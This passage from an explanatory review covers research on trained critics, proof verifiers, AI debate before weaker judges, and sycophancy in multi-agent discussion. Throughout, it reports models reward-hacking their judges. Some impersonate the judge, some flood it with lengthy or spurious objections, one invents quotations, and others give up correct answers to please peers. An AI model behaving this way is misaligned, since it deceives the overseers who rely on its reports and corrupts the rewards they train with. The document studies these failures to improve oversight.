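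This incentive is collaborative because the author gets a higher reward for fixing a flaw than for only reporting it. An author that finds a fatal error in its draft can get a reward of 0.24 by admitting the error, or 1 by repairing the proof and then describing it accurately. The checker is neither an opponent nor a partner, because its reward depends on agreeing with the expert and reporting real flaws, not on whether the author succeeds.

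The author's honesty depends on the checker's accuracy, though. If both miss the same error, the author receives full reward for a wrong proof and for wrongly judging it correct.

### Labels without experts

As the author improved, its errors became harder to find and the experts needed more time to score each proof, so DeepSeek gradually automated the scoring. The checker analyses each proof many times. When an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier grades that analysis several times, and the majority of the grades decides whether it is valid. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score. If no analysis finds a valid flaw, the proof receives 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

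Repeating the analysis helps when the checker finds a flaw only occasionally. If each analysis independently has a 20% chance of finding the flaw, eight analyses will find it 83% of the time and sixteen will find it 97% of the time. Repetition doesn't help with a flaw that the checker can never detect. A proof with such a flaw gets a score of 1 and goes into the training data as an example of correct work, which could make the checker's inability to detect such flaws permanent.

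This procedure replaced the human experts entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks, but they don't give a rate of agreement.

For the hardest competition problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then used the reported flaws to revise the best proofs. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 analyses. Mathematicians graded the proofs. As of November 2025, the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth in the latter. Both scores were at gold-medal level. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human contestant scored 90.

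When the model solved a problem completely, its proof had passed all 64 analyses, and on the other problems it typically identified the real flaws in its own work. Since people did the grading, this is better evidence than the rise from 0.85 to 0.96. But it is evidence for the whole system, including a great deal of computing power. DeepSeek didn't train an author without the meta-verifier, so we can't tell how much of the success depended on rewarding only confirmed flaws.

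### RLAC: one accusation at a time

The critic in *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; preprint November 2025) names only the point where a text or program is most likely to fail, whereas DeepSeek's checker gives an overall verdict. The paper starts from how much work it takes to check everything. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 separate facts, and a program may have an unlimited number of inputs.

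Let R be 1 if a piece of work passes a given check and 0 if it fails. A text is fully correct only if it passes every check, so its overall result is

R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ = min(R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ).

Only the smallest value counts, and one false fact makes it zero. If a critic could always find a failing point when there was one, a single check would be as good as checking the whole text. The critic is therefore trained to minimize R, and the author to maximize it.

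In each round, the author writes several versions of the same biography or program. The critic names one point in each, and an outside validator checks it. If the work fails on that point, the critic gets 1 and the author gets 0. Otherwise the scores are reversed.

Wu and colleagues use these results to form pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that makes a preferred output more likely relative to a rejected one. The author learns to prefer versions that passed over versions that failed on the same task. The critic makes several accusations against the same work, four for a biography and two for a program, and learns to prefer those the validator confirmed. An agent that is only prompted to challenge a reviewer gets no such feedback.

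For biographies, the validator is part of FactScore, a tool that checks facts against Wikipedia. Before looking up a fact, the validator checks that it appears in the sentence the critic named. Otherwise the critic could be rewarded for inventing a false statement and attributing it to the author, much as DeepSeek's early checker could invent a step in a proof.

For programs, the critic supplies an input that it predicts will make the code fail. The validator runs this input through a reference program and the author's program, then compares the outputs. In one task, the author had to write a function to resize a drawing canvas. Before training, the critic suggested enlarging an empty canvas, which the author's code handled correctly. After training, it suggested enlarging a canvas with a picture on it, and the code erased the picture.

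The reference programs are a possible weakness. Another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, wrote them, and Wu and colleagues kept those that passed the dataset's original tests. But the critic looks for unusual inputs that those tests may not cover. If the reference program is wrong on such an input, the critic gets a point for a bug that doesn't exist. Using GPT-4o to write the reference programs instead gave nearly the same final results.

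### What RLAC improved

The biography experiments used 120 people for training and 50 for testing. Wu and colleagues compared RLAC with FactTune-FS, which checks every fact, and with ArmoRM, a reward model that scores a text without looking anything up. They also tried RLAC with a frozen critic, which received no training, and with a validator that gave random answers. The table shows the results for eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

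| Training method | True facts per biography | False facts per biography | FactScore (share of facts that are true) | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 | – |
| FactTune-FS | 20.7 | 6.0 | 0.775 | 341,657 |
| ArmoRM | 21.0 | 10.0 | 0.677 | – |
| RLAC | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 | 48,000 |
| RLAC, frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 | not reported |
| RLAC, random validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 | not reported |

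RLAC removed more false facts than FactTune-FS with about a seventh of the checks. Over three runs, its average FactScore was 0.831, compared with 0.793 for FactTune-FS, and the standard deviation was below 0.02 for both. RLAC also scored higher with the larger Qwen3-8B (0.889 versus 0.867) and on texts about medical conditions (0.955 versus 0.945).

RLAC's biography scores have the same problem as DeepSeek's 0.96, because FactScore supplied both the validator and the final measurement. An author model that learned to exploit a weakness in FactScore would appear more truthful. FactTune-FS was also trained against FactScore, so comparing RLAC with it is fairer than comparing RLAC with the untrained model.

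The programming results don't have this problem, because Wu and colleagues measured them on separate benchmarks, but the gains are much smaller. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 55.1% before training, 55.9% after training on a fixed set of tests, and 56.6% after RLAC. RLAC needed only 2,000 training problems, about 9% of the number the other methods used, and 192,000 test runs instead of 7.86 million. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that running tests takes little compute, so needing fewer runs matters less here than it does for checking facts.

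Training with the random validator left the author slightly worse than before. Evidently, a critic rewarded for confirmed flaws learns nothing useful if the confirmation is meaningless.

### What happens when the critic stops learning

The comparison with the frozen critic is the most informative in the study, but its biography results are less clear than Wu and colleagues suggest. They regard the high FactScore of the author trained against the frozen critic as superficial, because that author had learned to state fewer facts, both true and false. They are right about this, but it also left fewer false facts than the author trained against the learning critic, 3.8 compared with 4.8. A reader who cares mainly about avoiding errors might prefer its biographies, though they offer four fewer true facts to someone who wants to learn about the person.

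The critics differ more clearly in their accusations. By the end of training, the validator confirmed only about 19% of the points that the frozen critic named as real errors. About 18% of all the facts in the test biographies by that critic's author were false, so the critic was probably doing little better than picking facts at random. The validator confirmed about 40% of the learning critic's points, although the share of false facts in its author's test biographies was also about 18%. These comparisons are rough because the accusations come from training and the error rates from the test.

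On programs, the share of the frozen critic's test inputs that exposed real bugs fell from 42.3% to 33.9% after three rounds, by which time its inputs had become minor variations on earlier ones. The learning critic stayed above 39%. The author trained against the learning critic improved from 91.5% to 93.3% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, while the one trained against the frozen critic reached 92.1%. The two differ by only two problems, so the evidence that a learning critic produces better programs is weaker than the evidence that it remains better at finding errors.

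A learning critic can also perform poorly at first. In the first rounds with Qwen3-8B, it often reported trivial or imaginary errors, and the author's FactScore fell from 0.653 to 0.641 before rising.

### False alarms and missed flaws

DeepSeek's checker and RLAC's critic are both rewarded for a reported flaw only if it is confirmed, but false alarms have different consequences for them. DeepSeek's checker loses its whole reward if it invents a flaw in a correct proof, and it can avoid that risk by approving the proof. RLAC's critic can't do this because its prompt requires it to report exactly one factual error or one failing input, even if the work is perfect.

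RLAC's critic therefore does best by always reporting the flaw it rates most likely, however low that likelihood is. If the work has no flaws, every accusation fails, and the critic gets no training signal because DPO needs a confirmed accusation to compare with the failed ones. As a result, it never learns to recognise finished work. This is acceptable in training, where a validator filters the accusations, but more than half of the reports would be false alarms for a person using the critic directly.

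In RLAC, a false alarm also benefits the author. About 60% of the learning critic's accusations failed, and each failure earned the author credit for a biography that on average still contained several false facts. A text with five errors can score higher than a text with one if the critic names a true fact in the first and the only false one in the second. Over many samples, texts with more errors should be caught more often, and the author's improvement suggests that they were.

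RLAC therefore doesn't penalize flaws that the critic never names, at least in that round, though they may come up in another version of the same text. In DeepSeek's method, an expert's score gives some protection against missed flaws, because a checker that approves a wrong proof earns no reward. It gives less protection against further flaws in a proof the checker has already rejected, and there is none when automatic labels replace the experts.

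The validators also differ in how independent they are of the critic. DeepSeek eventually trained one model to do both the checking and the meta-verification, so the validator can easily make the same mistakes as the critic. Checking a claim against Wikipedia or running a program doesn't depend on the critic's opinion, but these checks are available only for some kinds of work.

### Tasks without an outside validator

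Two studies from October 2026 show what can go wrong when no encyclopedia or test can confirm whether a flaw is real. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) applied RLAC to judgments about people, with a frozen copy of the model being trained as the validator. Compared with the untrained model, RLAC gained 10.6 points on following users' preferences, 2.3 on recognising sentiment and 1.5 on explaining people's intentions, but lost 1.2 on recognising humour.

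Ong and colleagues compared RLAC with their own method, which did better on all four tasks. Their method considers two possible answers at a time. The frozen model writes several tests that would favour one answer over the other, then checks which ones the video or conversation satisfies. It may abstain when the evidence is insufficient. The answer with the best balance of evidence gets the reward.

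Their results suggest why a single accusation may be too little when the validator is weak. One test picked the right one of two sentiments 54% of the time, while twelve tests together did so 69% of the time. Writing new tests for each new set of answers raised the score on user preferences to 77.8%, from 46.6% with a fixed set of tests. The model that wrote the tests stayed frozen, so a critic may not always need training to keep up with an author, as long as it responds to the author's latest output.

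*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites RLAC and uses an adversary to attack the grading instead of the answer. For open-ended medical tasks, a model writes both the question and a rubric, which lists points a good answer should contain and errors it should avoid. An adversary then tries to write an answer that scores as high as possible while being as useless as possible. A model that hasn't seen the rubric tries to write a helpful answer.

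The adversary wins unless the helpful answer scores at least 0.20 higher. By this standard, nearly 99% of the rubrics could be exploited. That figure is less extreme than it sounds, because a rubric that preferred the helpful answer by 0.19 would also fail. But in about a third of the 12,147 successful attacks, the answer contained wrong statements that no rubric item penalised.

Dai and colleagues repair each rubric in at most two rounds by adding items that favour the helpful answer, and then train a model on the result. With a 9-billion-parameter model, their full method scored 10.9 points higher on a medical benchmark than training on unrepaired tasks. Most of that gain came from other improvements to the tasks and rubrics, since adding the adversary to a system that already had them raised the score by 2.7 points.

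## Debate experiments: an opposing critic before a weaker judge

DeepSeek and the RLAC researchers could confirm a reported flaw with an expert's score, Wikipedia or a running program. Debate is meant for questions where no such check exists and the only validator is a judge who knows less than the models. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements before a person decides which one won. The game is zero-sum, so each model's reward depends only on beating the other.

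"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on vacation. One model, Alice, answers Alaska, and another, Bob, answers Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to decide whether Bob is right about passports, rather than compare every destination. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has stopped defending Alaska against Bali.

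The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, each model does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues saw the claim as something to test by experiment, and expected the result to depend on the setting.

### Why a lie might be easy to refute

Some lies are easy to refute because the liar has to keep adding details. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers up to 16, when there are six. Bob asks how many there are up to 8. If she truthfully says four, she is committed to three primes between 9 and 16, where there are only two. Bob picks that half and asks again. After four questions Alice is claiming that one particular number is prime when it isn't, and the judge can check that number. For a billion numbers Bob would need about 30 questions, while the judge would still check only one number.

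Irving and colleagues generalise this with an analogy from complexity theory. They replace the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the question q. A single author can use H to settle questions of the form

∃x H(q, x),

or "is there an x that passes the check?" These questions make up the class NP. An opponent extends this to

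∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

or "is there an x that survives every objection y?" If the debaters can alternate for a polynomial number of turns, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. But this assumes perfect debaters, and a judge who never makes a mistake about the final point.

Irving and colleagues also tried a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels, and two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents couldn't lie about a pixel's value, however, and Irving and colleagues warn that debate needs revealed evidence that can't be faked. The economic models of opposed advocates have much the same requirement.

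### Consultants who must defend wrong answers

Later experiments often compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears one model defend an answer unopposed. Many used QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts. According to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), early experiments with short debates did not make judges more accurate. Debate beat consultancy in later experiments where only the debaters could read the text. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges under this condition, and that optimising the debaters for persuasiveness helped the judges further.

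The same year, a group led by Zachary Kenton tested debate on tasks the judge could see in full, such as mathematics, coding and logic problems, and found smaller gains over consultancy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that part of debate's earlier advantage came from debaters supplying evidence the judge lacked.

The choice of baseline also made debate look better. In some experiments, the researchers told the consultant which answer to defend, and assigned the wrong one half the time. Suppose the consultant knows the right answer to 90% of two-choice questions and the judge believes whatever it hears. The judge is then right 50% of the time when the researchers assign the answers, and 90% of the time when the consultant defends the answer it believes. If judges were right 80% of the time after a debate, debate would look 30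 points better than the first kind of consultancy and 10 points worse than the second. Assigning the answers fairly tests how a judge copes with an adviser who often lies, but it is a poor measure of what a critic adds when the model being criticized is trying to be right.

Kenton's group had already let one debater choose its answer, while the other had to oppose it. Elasky and colleagues dropped that obligation too.

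### A critic that is free to agree

In the debate experiments, an author model solves a problem, and a second copy of the same model, the critic, reads the solution and declares whether it agrees. Both then make speeches in two rounds, and neither may change sides. A weaker model, the judge, decides whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the judge sees the same solution and hears the author defend it, but there is no critic.

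Elasky and colleagues call this a "COLLABORATIVE" review in their prompts. They tell the critic that it wins by agreeing with a correct solution or finding the problem in a wrong one, and that it loses if it disagrees with a solution the judge finds correct. This critic gains by being right, even when the author also wins, so it isn't an adversarial evaluator. Elasky and colleagues didn't train any of the models, so the incentive exists only as a role in the prompt.

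The experiments used 976 programming-contest problems from CodeContests+, which has hidden tests for each problem, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a model must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and predict the output for a new grid. A prediction is correct only if every cell matches.

The measure was macro-F1. For one class of answers, F1 combines precision and recall:

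F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for correct answers and the F1 for wrong ones. If 74 of 100 programs are correct, a judge that approves everything is 74% accurate. Its F1 is 0.85 on the correct programs and zero on the wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43.

| Author and critic (share of problems solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in points | Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all verdicts |
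|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Code | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | Code | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% |

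The first three gains are statistically significant. The last two results are consistent with no effect, although the experiments could have missed a gain of three to five points.

Where debate helped, it did so mainly by making the judge accept fewer wrong answers. The last column understates this improvement because it gives shares of all verdicts, including those on correct answers. About 26% of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong, and the judge accepted roughly 61% of these after consultancy and 33% after debate. False rejections of correct answers changed by less than three points in all three successful pairings. However, macro-F1 gives extra weight to the rarer wrong answers, and the first pairing's accuracy rose by 7.4 points, about half of its gain in macro-F1.

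The extra computation doesn't seem to explain the result. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants instead of one, macro-F1 rose by an insignificant 2.1 points in the first pairing and fell by 5.6 points in the last.

Using a stronger judge helped almost as much as adding a critic. When Qwen3.5-122B itself judged the first pairing, macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while after debate it stayed at about 0.84, so debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. A developer who trusts the stronger model enough to use it as a critic could therefore consider making it the judge. Debate is of more interest when the stronger model can't be the judge, for example because the judge has to be a person.

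The rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as judges of a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. With the larger Qwen model, the short version used about half as many tokens. In the weakest pairing, the rebuttals turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but overall macro-F1 did not improve.

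### When the critic helped

Models are often better at checking solutions than at writing them. Elasky and colleagues found this in every author model they studied, but it didn't predict where debate would help. They propose that, for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of summarising it.

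The first condition compares the critic with a judge who sees only the solution. The critic was clearly better in the three successful pairings, but slightly worse with gpt-oss and only 0.7 points better with the smaller Qwen models.

To test the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read the judges' correct verdicts and note whether the judge had done any checking of its own. The table lists these rates alongside the critics' recall and precision, calculated from the published error counts. A critic counts as reporting a flaw whenever it disagrees with the author.

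| Author and judge | Critic's recall | Critic's precision | Judge checked the work: consultancy | Judge checked the work: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73% | 85% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 97% | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 49% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 47% | 83% | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 63% | 67% | 67% | 53% |

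The Opus and gpt-oss critics were about equally good at catching wrong answers, but only the Opus critic helped its judge. The gpt-oss judge checked much less when a critic was added, and less still (16%) when it saw only the critic's first statement.

These rates are rough because no person checked the labels Claude Opus assigned. Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so the study can't show whether either alone would be enough. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

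All five critics approved wrong answers more often than they objected to correct ones. They falsely objected to at most 1.7% of all answers on the puzzles, compared with 3.0% to 10.7% on code. Elasky and colleagues think the difference arises because a critic can easily write a plausible but mistaken account of what a program does, whereas a puzzle's worked examples expose a false rule.

The Opus pairing also benefited from the critic's freedom to agree. When the judge saw only the solution, 21.0% of its verdicts were rejections of correct answers. This fell to 0.8% when the judge also saw the critic's first statement, a drop that a critic told to object would have been very unlikely to produce.

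### Two examples that went differently

Elasky and colleagues illustrate their two conditions with one debate that worked and one that failed, but the full transcripts in their appendix show something different in both cases.

The first problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, where a node's subtree is the node itself and everything below it. The root's subtree contains all n nodes, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one, so the smallest possible sum is

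n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1.

The author's program rejects sums below n but not those between n and 2n − 1. For n = 3 and s = 3, it should answer "No", because the sum can't be less than 5, but it answers "Yes" and prints a tree whose subtree sizes add up to 5.

Without a critic, the judge repeated the sample cases and approved the program. After the debate, it tried n = 3 and s = 3 and rejected the program. Elasky and colleagues say that the critic pointed out the bound of 2n − 1 and the judge then checked it, but in the transcript the critic agrees with the author. While reasoning about its first speech, the critic did work out the bound and found that the program would fail for n = 2 and s = 2. It then noted that it wasn't allowed to change its position, and argued that the program was correct. The judge devised the test of n = 3 and s = 3 itself and ruled against both the critic and the author.

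The author dismisses "extreme edge cases like `2 2`" in its reply, so the author and the judge may have seen the critic's reasoning, which may have helped the judge. Even so, being free to choose a side was of little use to the critic because it had to choose before it had finished checking.

Something similar happened in a puzzle debate between the Opus models. The author predicted a grid containing two copies of the input. The critic suspected that the second copy was a mistake, but it couldn't work out the right grid, so it dropped the objection and agreed with the author. The judge took up the objection, found only one copy in each of the five worked examples, and rejected the prediction. The critic's verdict was wrong, but its discarded doubt again helped the judge.

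The failed debate comes from the gpt-oss pairing. The problem asks how many grid points to block so that no path of horizontal and vertical steps can leave a circle of radius n. The program in the transcript has a special case for n = 0 and correctly prints 1. Elasky and colleagues report that the program gives the wrong output for n = 0, that the critic correctly objected, and that the judge invented the special case to defend the program. The critic was wrong about n = 0, and also wrong to claim that the program simply multiplies n by 4.

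The program is wrong for a different reason. It prints 16 for n = 4, but the right answer is 20. Its formula takes the smallest power of two that is at least n and multiplies it by 4, which happens to fit all the sample cases. The critic endorsed this formula, and the judge used it to compute the "expected" outputs it checked the program against. So the critic reached the right verdict for invented reasons, as DeepSeek's early checker could, and the judge was right to dismiss those reasons.

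The two examples weaken the explanation that judges succeed by confirming a critic's objection and fail by ignoring a good one, but they don't overturn the average results, which rest on hundreds of verdicts.

### Telling the judge to be sceptical

The original judge prompt included instructions to treat the author's defence as biased and to trace the code on at least one example. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and some related instructions, macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774 in the first pairing, but macro-F1 after debate barely changed. Debate's advantage fell to 7.3 points, which they consider the more reliable estimate.

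*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, explains that the sceptical prompt led to many more false rejections without a corresponding drop in false acceptances. In one case, the author and the critic both correctly called a program sound, but the judge rejected it because of a supposed error with a negative list index, which the preceding line of code prevents.

False rejections can't be the whole explanation, however, because they made up only 3.5% of the judge's verdicts after consultancy under the original prompt. Removing all of them would have raised macro-F1 to about 0.73, so to reach 0.774 the judge must also have accepted fewer wrong programs. That is plausible because the original prompt was partly lenient. Under it, the judge was supposed to reject a program only with a concrete failing input and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt.

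The simpler prompt isn't better for every judge. It lowered gpt-oss-20B's macro-F1 by 2.4 to 6.9 points, depending on the format. Part of that drop may have occurred because the judge more often returned its verdict in a form the researchers' software couldn't read.

### Where the answers can't be checked

Elasky and colleagues chose code and puzzles because they could check the judge's verdicts. Debate is meant for work that is harder to check, such as a research proposal, and it is unknown whether the results carry over to such work.

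Even tests written to check answers can be wrong. In the team's earlier debates on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of the answers that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues blame the tests. Their review, done mostly by models, flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. One task requires a series of dates that includes both the first and last day, so January 1 to 10 should give ten dates, but the test accepts only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge approved them, and the benchmark recorded an error.

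They also left out mathematics problems graded only on the final answer. In pilot debates, models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense. A critic that correctly exposed such a step would still have been arguing against an answer graded as correct.

### Critics trained to win

Irving and colleagues intended training to reward the critic for winning, and none of these results show what a critic does under that reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained such a critic at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model judge supplies the reward. Its main weakness is reward hacking, in which the author model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

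A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both author and critic on mathematics problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the author's final answer. The judge voted eight times. The author's reward was its share of the votes and the critic's was the rest, so six votes for the author gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but didn't use them to set rewards in the main experiment.

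Without a critic, the author learned to impersonate the judge or an imaginary critic in its solutions. At 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its solutions, and by 60% it did so in nearly all of them. The judge's explanations fell from 3,000 words to 500, and the author's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the author didn't learn to do this, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

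The peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic did not become honest, though. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. This happened whether its instructions were to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against every solution. The reward encourages this behaviour because 1 − r includes no penalty for a false alarm. The critic learned to point out steps that the author had skipped, but also to quibble about whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers.

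Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge favoured, and soon won on almost every problem. Only word limits (50 to 150 words) prevented this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic trained this way will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. In similar experiments by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, the author's accuracy rose while the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

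Rebuttals helped more here than in the untrained debates, but only when the judge was weakened so that it couldn't reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. The critic facing this judge learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the author's solution. Letting the author reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from a rebuttal with the normal judge.

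In a separate test, a critic earned reward for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured. It improved only slowly, although a critic trained just to classify solutions learned to do so accurately. So the judge was hard to persuade even for a model that could learn which solutions were correct.

A critic can correct some of a judge's errors but not others. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes experiments with small models in a version of the word game Codenames. A clue-giver tries to lead a guesser to the good words and away from four bad ones, and a deliberately flawed program judges the clue. One judge ignored two of the bad words. When the clue-giver was given extra reward for fooling it, this judge was right about only 25% of clues. Adding a trained critic that pointed out dangerous bad words raised this to 91%. Another judge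 looked at every word but underestimated how close two of the bad ones were to the clue. Even with the critic, it was right about only 65% of clues, because it still misjudged those two words when the critic pointed them out.

The judges in these recent experiments were all models or programs, while Irving and colleagues intended the judges to be people. People may make better judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a difference in favour of human judges, so experiments with model judges could understate how much debate would help a person.

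## Groups of AI agents: assigned disagreement as a remedy for sycophancy

In the debate experiments, one model criticised and another judged. Many groups of AI agents have no assigned critic or judge. Several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and answer again, and the designers hope the group will settle on the right answer. But an agent that starts with the right answer may give it up to agree with the others. One possible remedy is to tell some of the agents to be less agreeable.

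Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* with two open models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, in groups of two or three. Each agent first answered a multiple-choice question alone and explained its answer in at most 100 words. It then read the other agents' answers and answered again, for five rounds. Some groups also had a judge, another model that had to pick one of the agents' answers. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and MMLU Pro, a harder set on academic subjects.

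### How often disagreements collapse

Yao and colleagues say that a disagreement collapses if at least one agent starts with the right answer, another agent disagrees, and the group does not end up agreeing on the right answer. The disagreement collapse rate is the share of disagreements with at least one initially correct agent that collapse.

Suppose two agents answer 100 questions. Both are right on 80, both are wrong on 8, and on the other 12 one is right and one is wrong. After the discussion, they agree on the right answer to 3 of the 12 and on a wrong answer to 7, and they still disagree about 2. The collapse rate is

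(7 + 2) / 12 = 75%.

If a coin toss settles any remaining disagreement, the pair would have scored 86 on average without discussion and scores 84 with it. A high collapse rate can therefore occur with only a small loss of accuracy, because the rate is calculated only over the disputed questions.

The collapse rate also counts a stalemate as a collapse, so it is not a measure of sycophancy. If both agents had kept their first answers throughout, the rate would have been 100%, even though neither had given in to the other.

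The table shows some of the results for agents with no instructions about how agreeable to be.

| Group | Questions | One agent alone | Group without judge | Collapse rate without judge | Group with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Llama | CommonsenseQA | 85.01% | 83.70% | 86.36% | 85.25% |
| 2 Qwen | CommonsenseQA | 85.50% | 83.62% | 81.71% | 86.65% |
| 3 Llama | CommonsenseQA | 85.01% | 84.52% | 49.35% | 85.42% |
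| 2 Llama | MMLU Pro | 62.90% | 62.00% | 62.14% | 65.60% |
| 2 Qwen | MMLU Pro | 66.46% | 66.60% | 62.67% | 71.10% |
| 3 Qwen | MMLU Pro | 66.46% | 72.10% | 31.66% | 72.80% |

The two Llama agents had the highest collapse rate on CommonsenseQA. They failed to agree on the right answer in 19 of every 22 disputes, and the pair was 1.3 points less accurate than a single Llama agent. The loss is probably this small because two copies of the same model rarely disagree.

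Groups of three did better, but their collapse rates aren't quite comparable with those of pairs. In some of their disputes, two of the three agents were already right and only had to persuade the third. Adding a judge also changes the measure, because a judge has to choose and can't leave a stalemate. A judge that chose at random between one right answer and one wrong one would have a collapse rate of 50%. With a judge, the rates for pairs ranged from 36% to 46%, so judges improved on chance by less than the drop from 86% suggests.

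To find out whether sycophancy was responsible, Yao and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, read the discussions and score how far each agent echoed the others instead of reasoning for itself. Agents with higher scores gave up right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. For judges, the correlation between the score and the collapse rate was 0.64. The first figure is less striking than it looks, because they had instructed GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their answers to match others, and an agent that often gives up right answers will often fit that description.

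The agents echoed one another more after the first round, so Yao and colleagues recommend stopping after two or three rounds.

### From troublemaker to peacemaker

In the main experiment, a system prompt set each agent to one of eight levels of agreeableness. A level 1 agent, the "troublemaker", had to put accuracy first even if this meant disagreeing, with the instruction "Do not adjust your views simply to please others." A level 4 agent had to balance support and information. A level 8 agent, the "peacemaker", had to please the other agents and tell them what they wanted to hear, even at the expense of the facts.

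The name "troublemaker" is misleading, because none of the prompts included an instruction to object. A troublemaker could agree if it thought its partner was right. The experiment tests the effect of permitting disagreement, so it shows less about critics that must always find fault.

Yao and colleagues tried every combination of levels, including agents with no such instruction. Pairs of Qwen agents did worst on CommonsenseQA when both were peacemakers, with an accuracy of 81.98%. The best combination reached 83.87%, but a Qwen pair without such instructions reached 83.62%. The 0.25-point gain is about three of the benchmark's 1,221 questions, and the best of 45 combinations would probably look slightly better by luck alone.

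The levels mattered more when a Qwen agent worked with a Llama agent. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA ranged from 78.95% to 82.06%, compared with 81.00% without instructions. On MMLU Pro, the gap between the best and worst combinations of these two models was 5.9 points, the largest in the study. The best mixed pair on CommonsenseQA was still 3.4 points less accurate than Qwen alone.

Yao and colleagues recommend combining peacemakers with troublemakers, because a group can still reach a conclusion if someone in it will yield. Their best group of three on CommonsenseQA had one peacemaker and two troublemakers. But the pairs of Qwen and Llama did best on the same questions when both agents were troublemakers. The evidence against making every agent a peacemaker is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular mixture.

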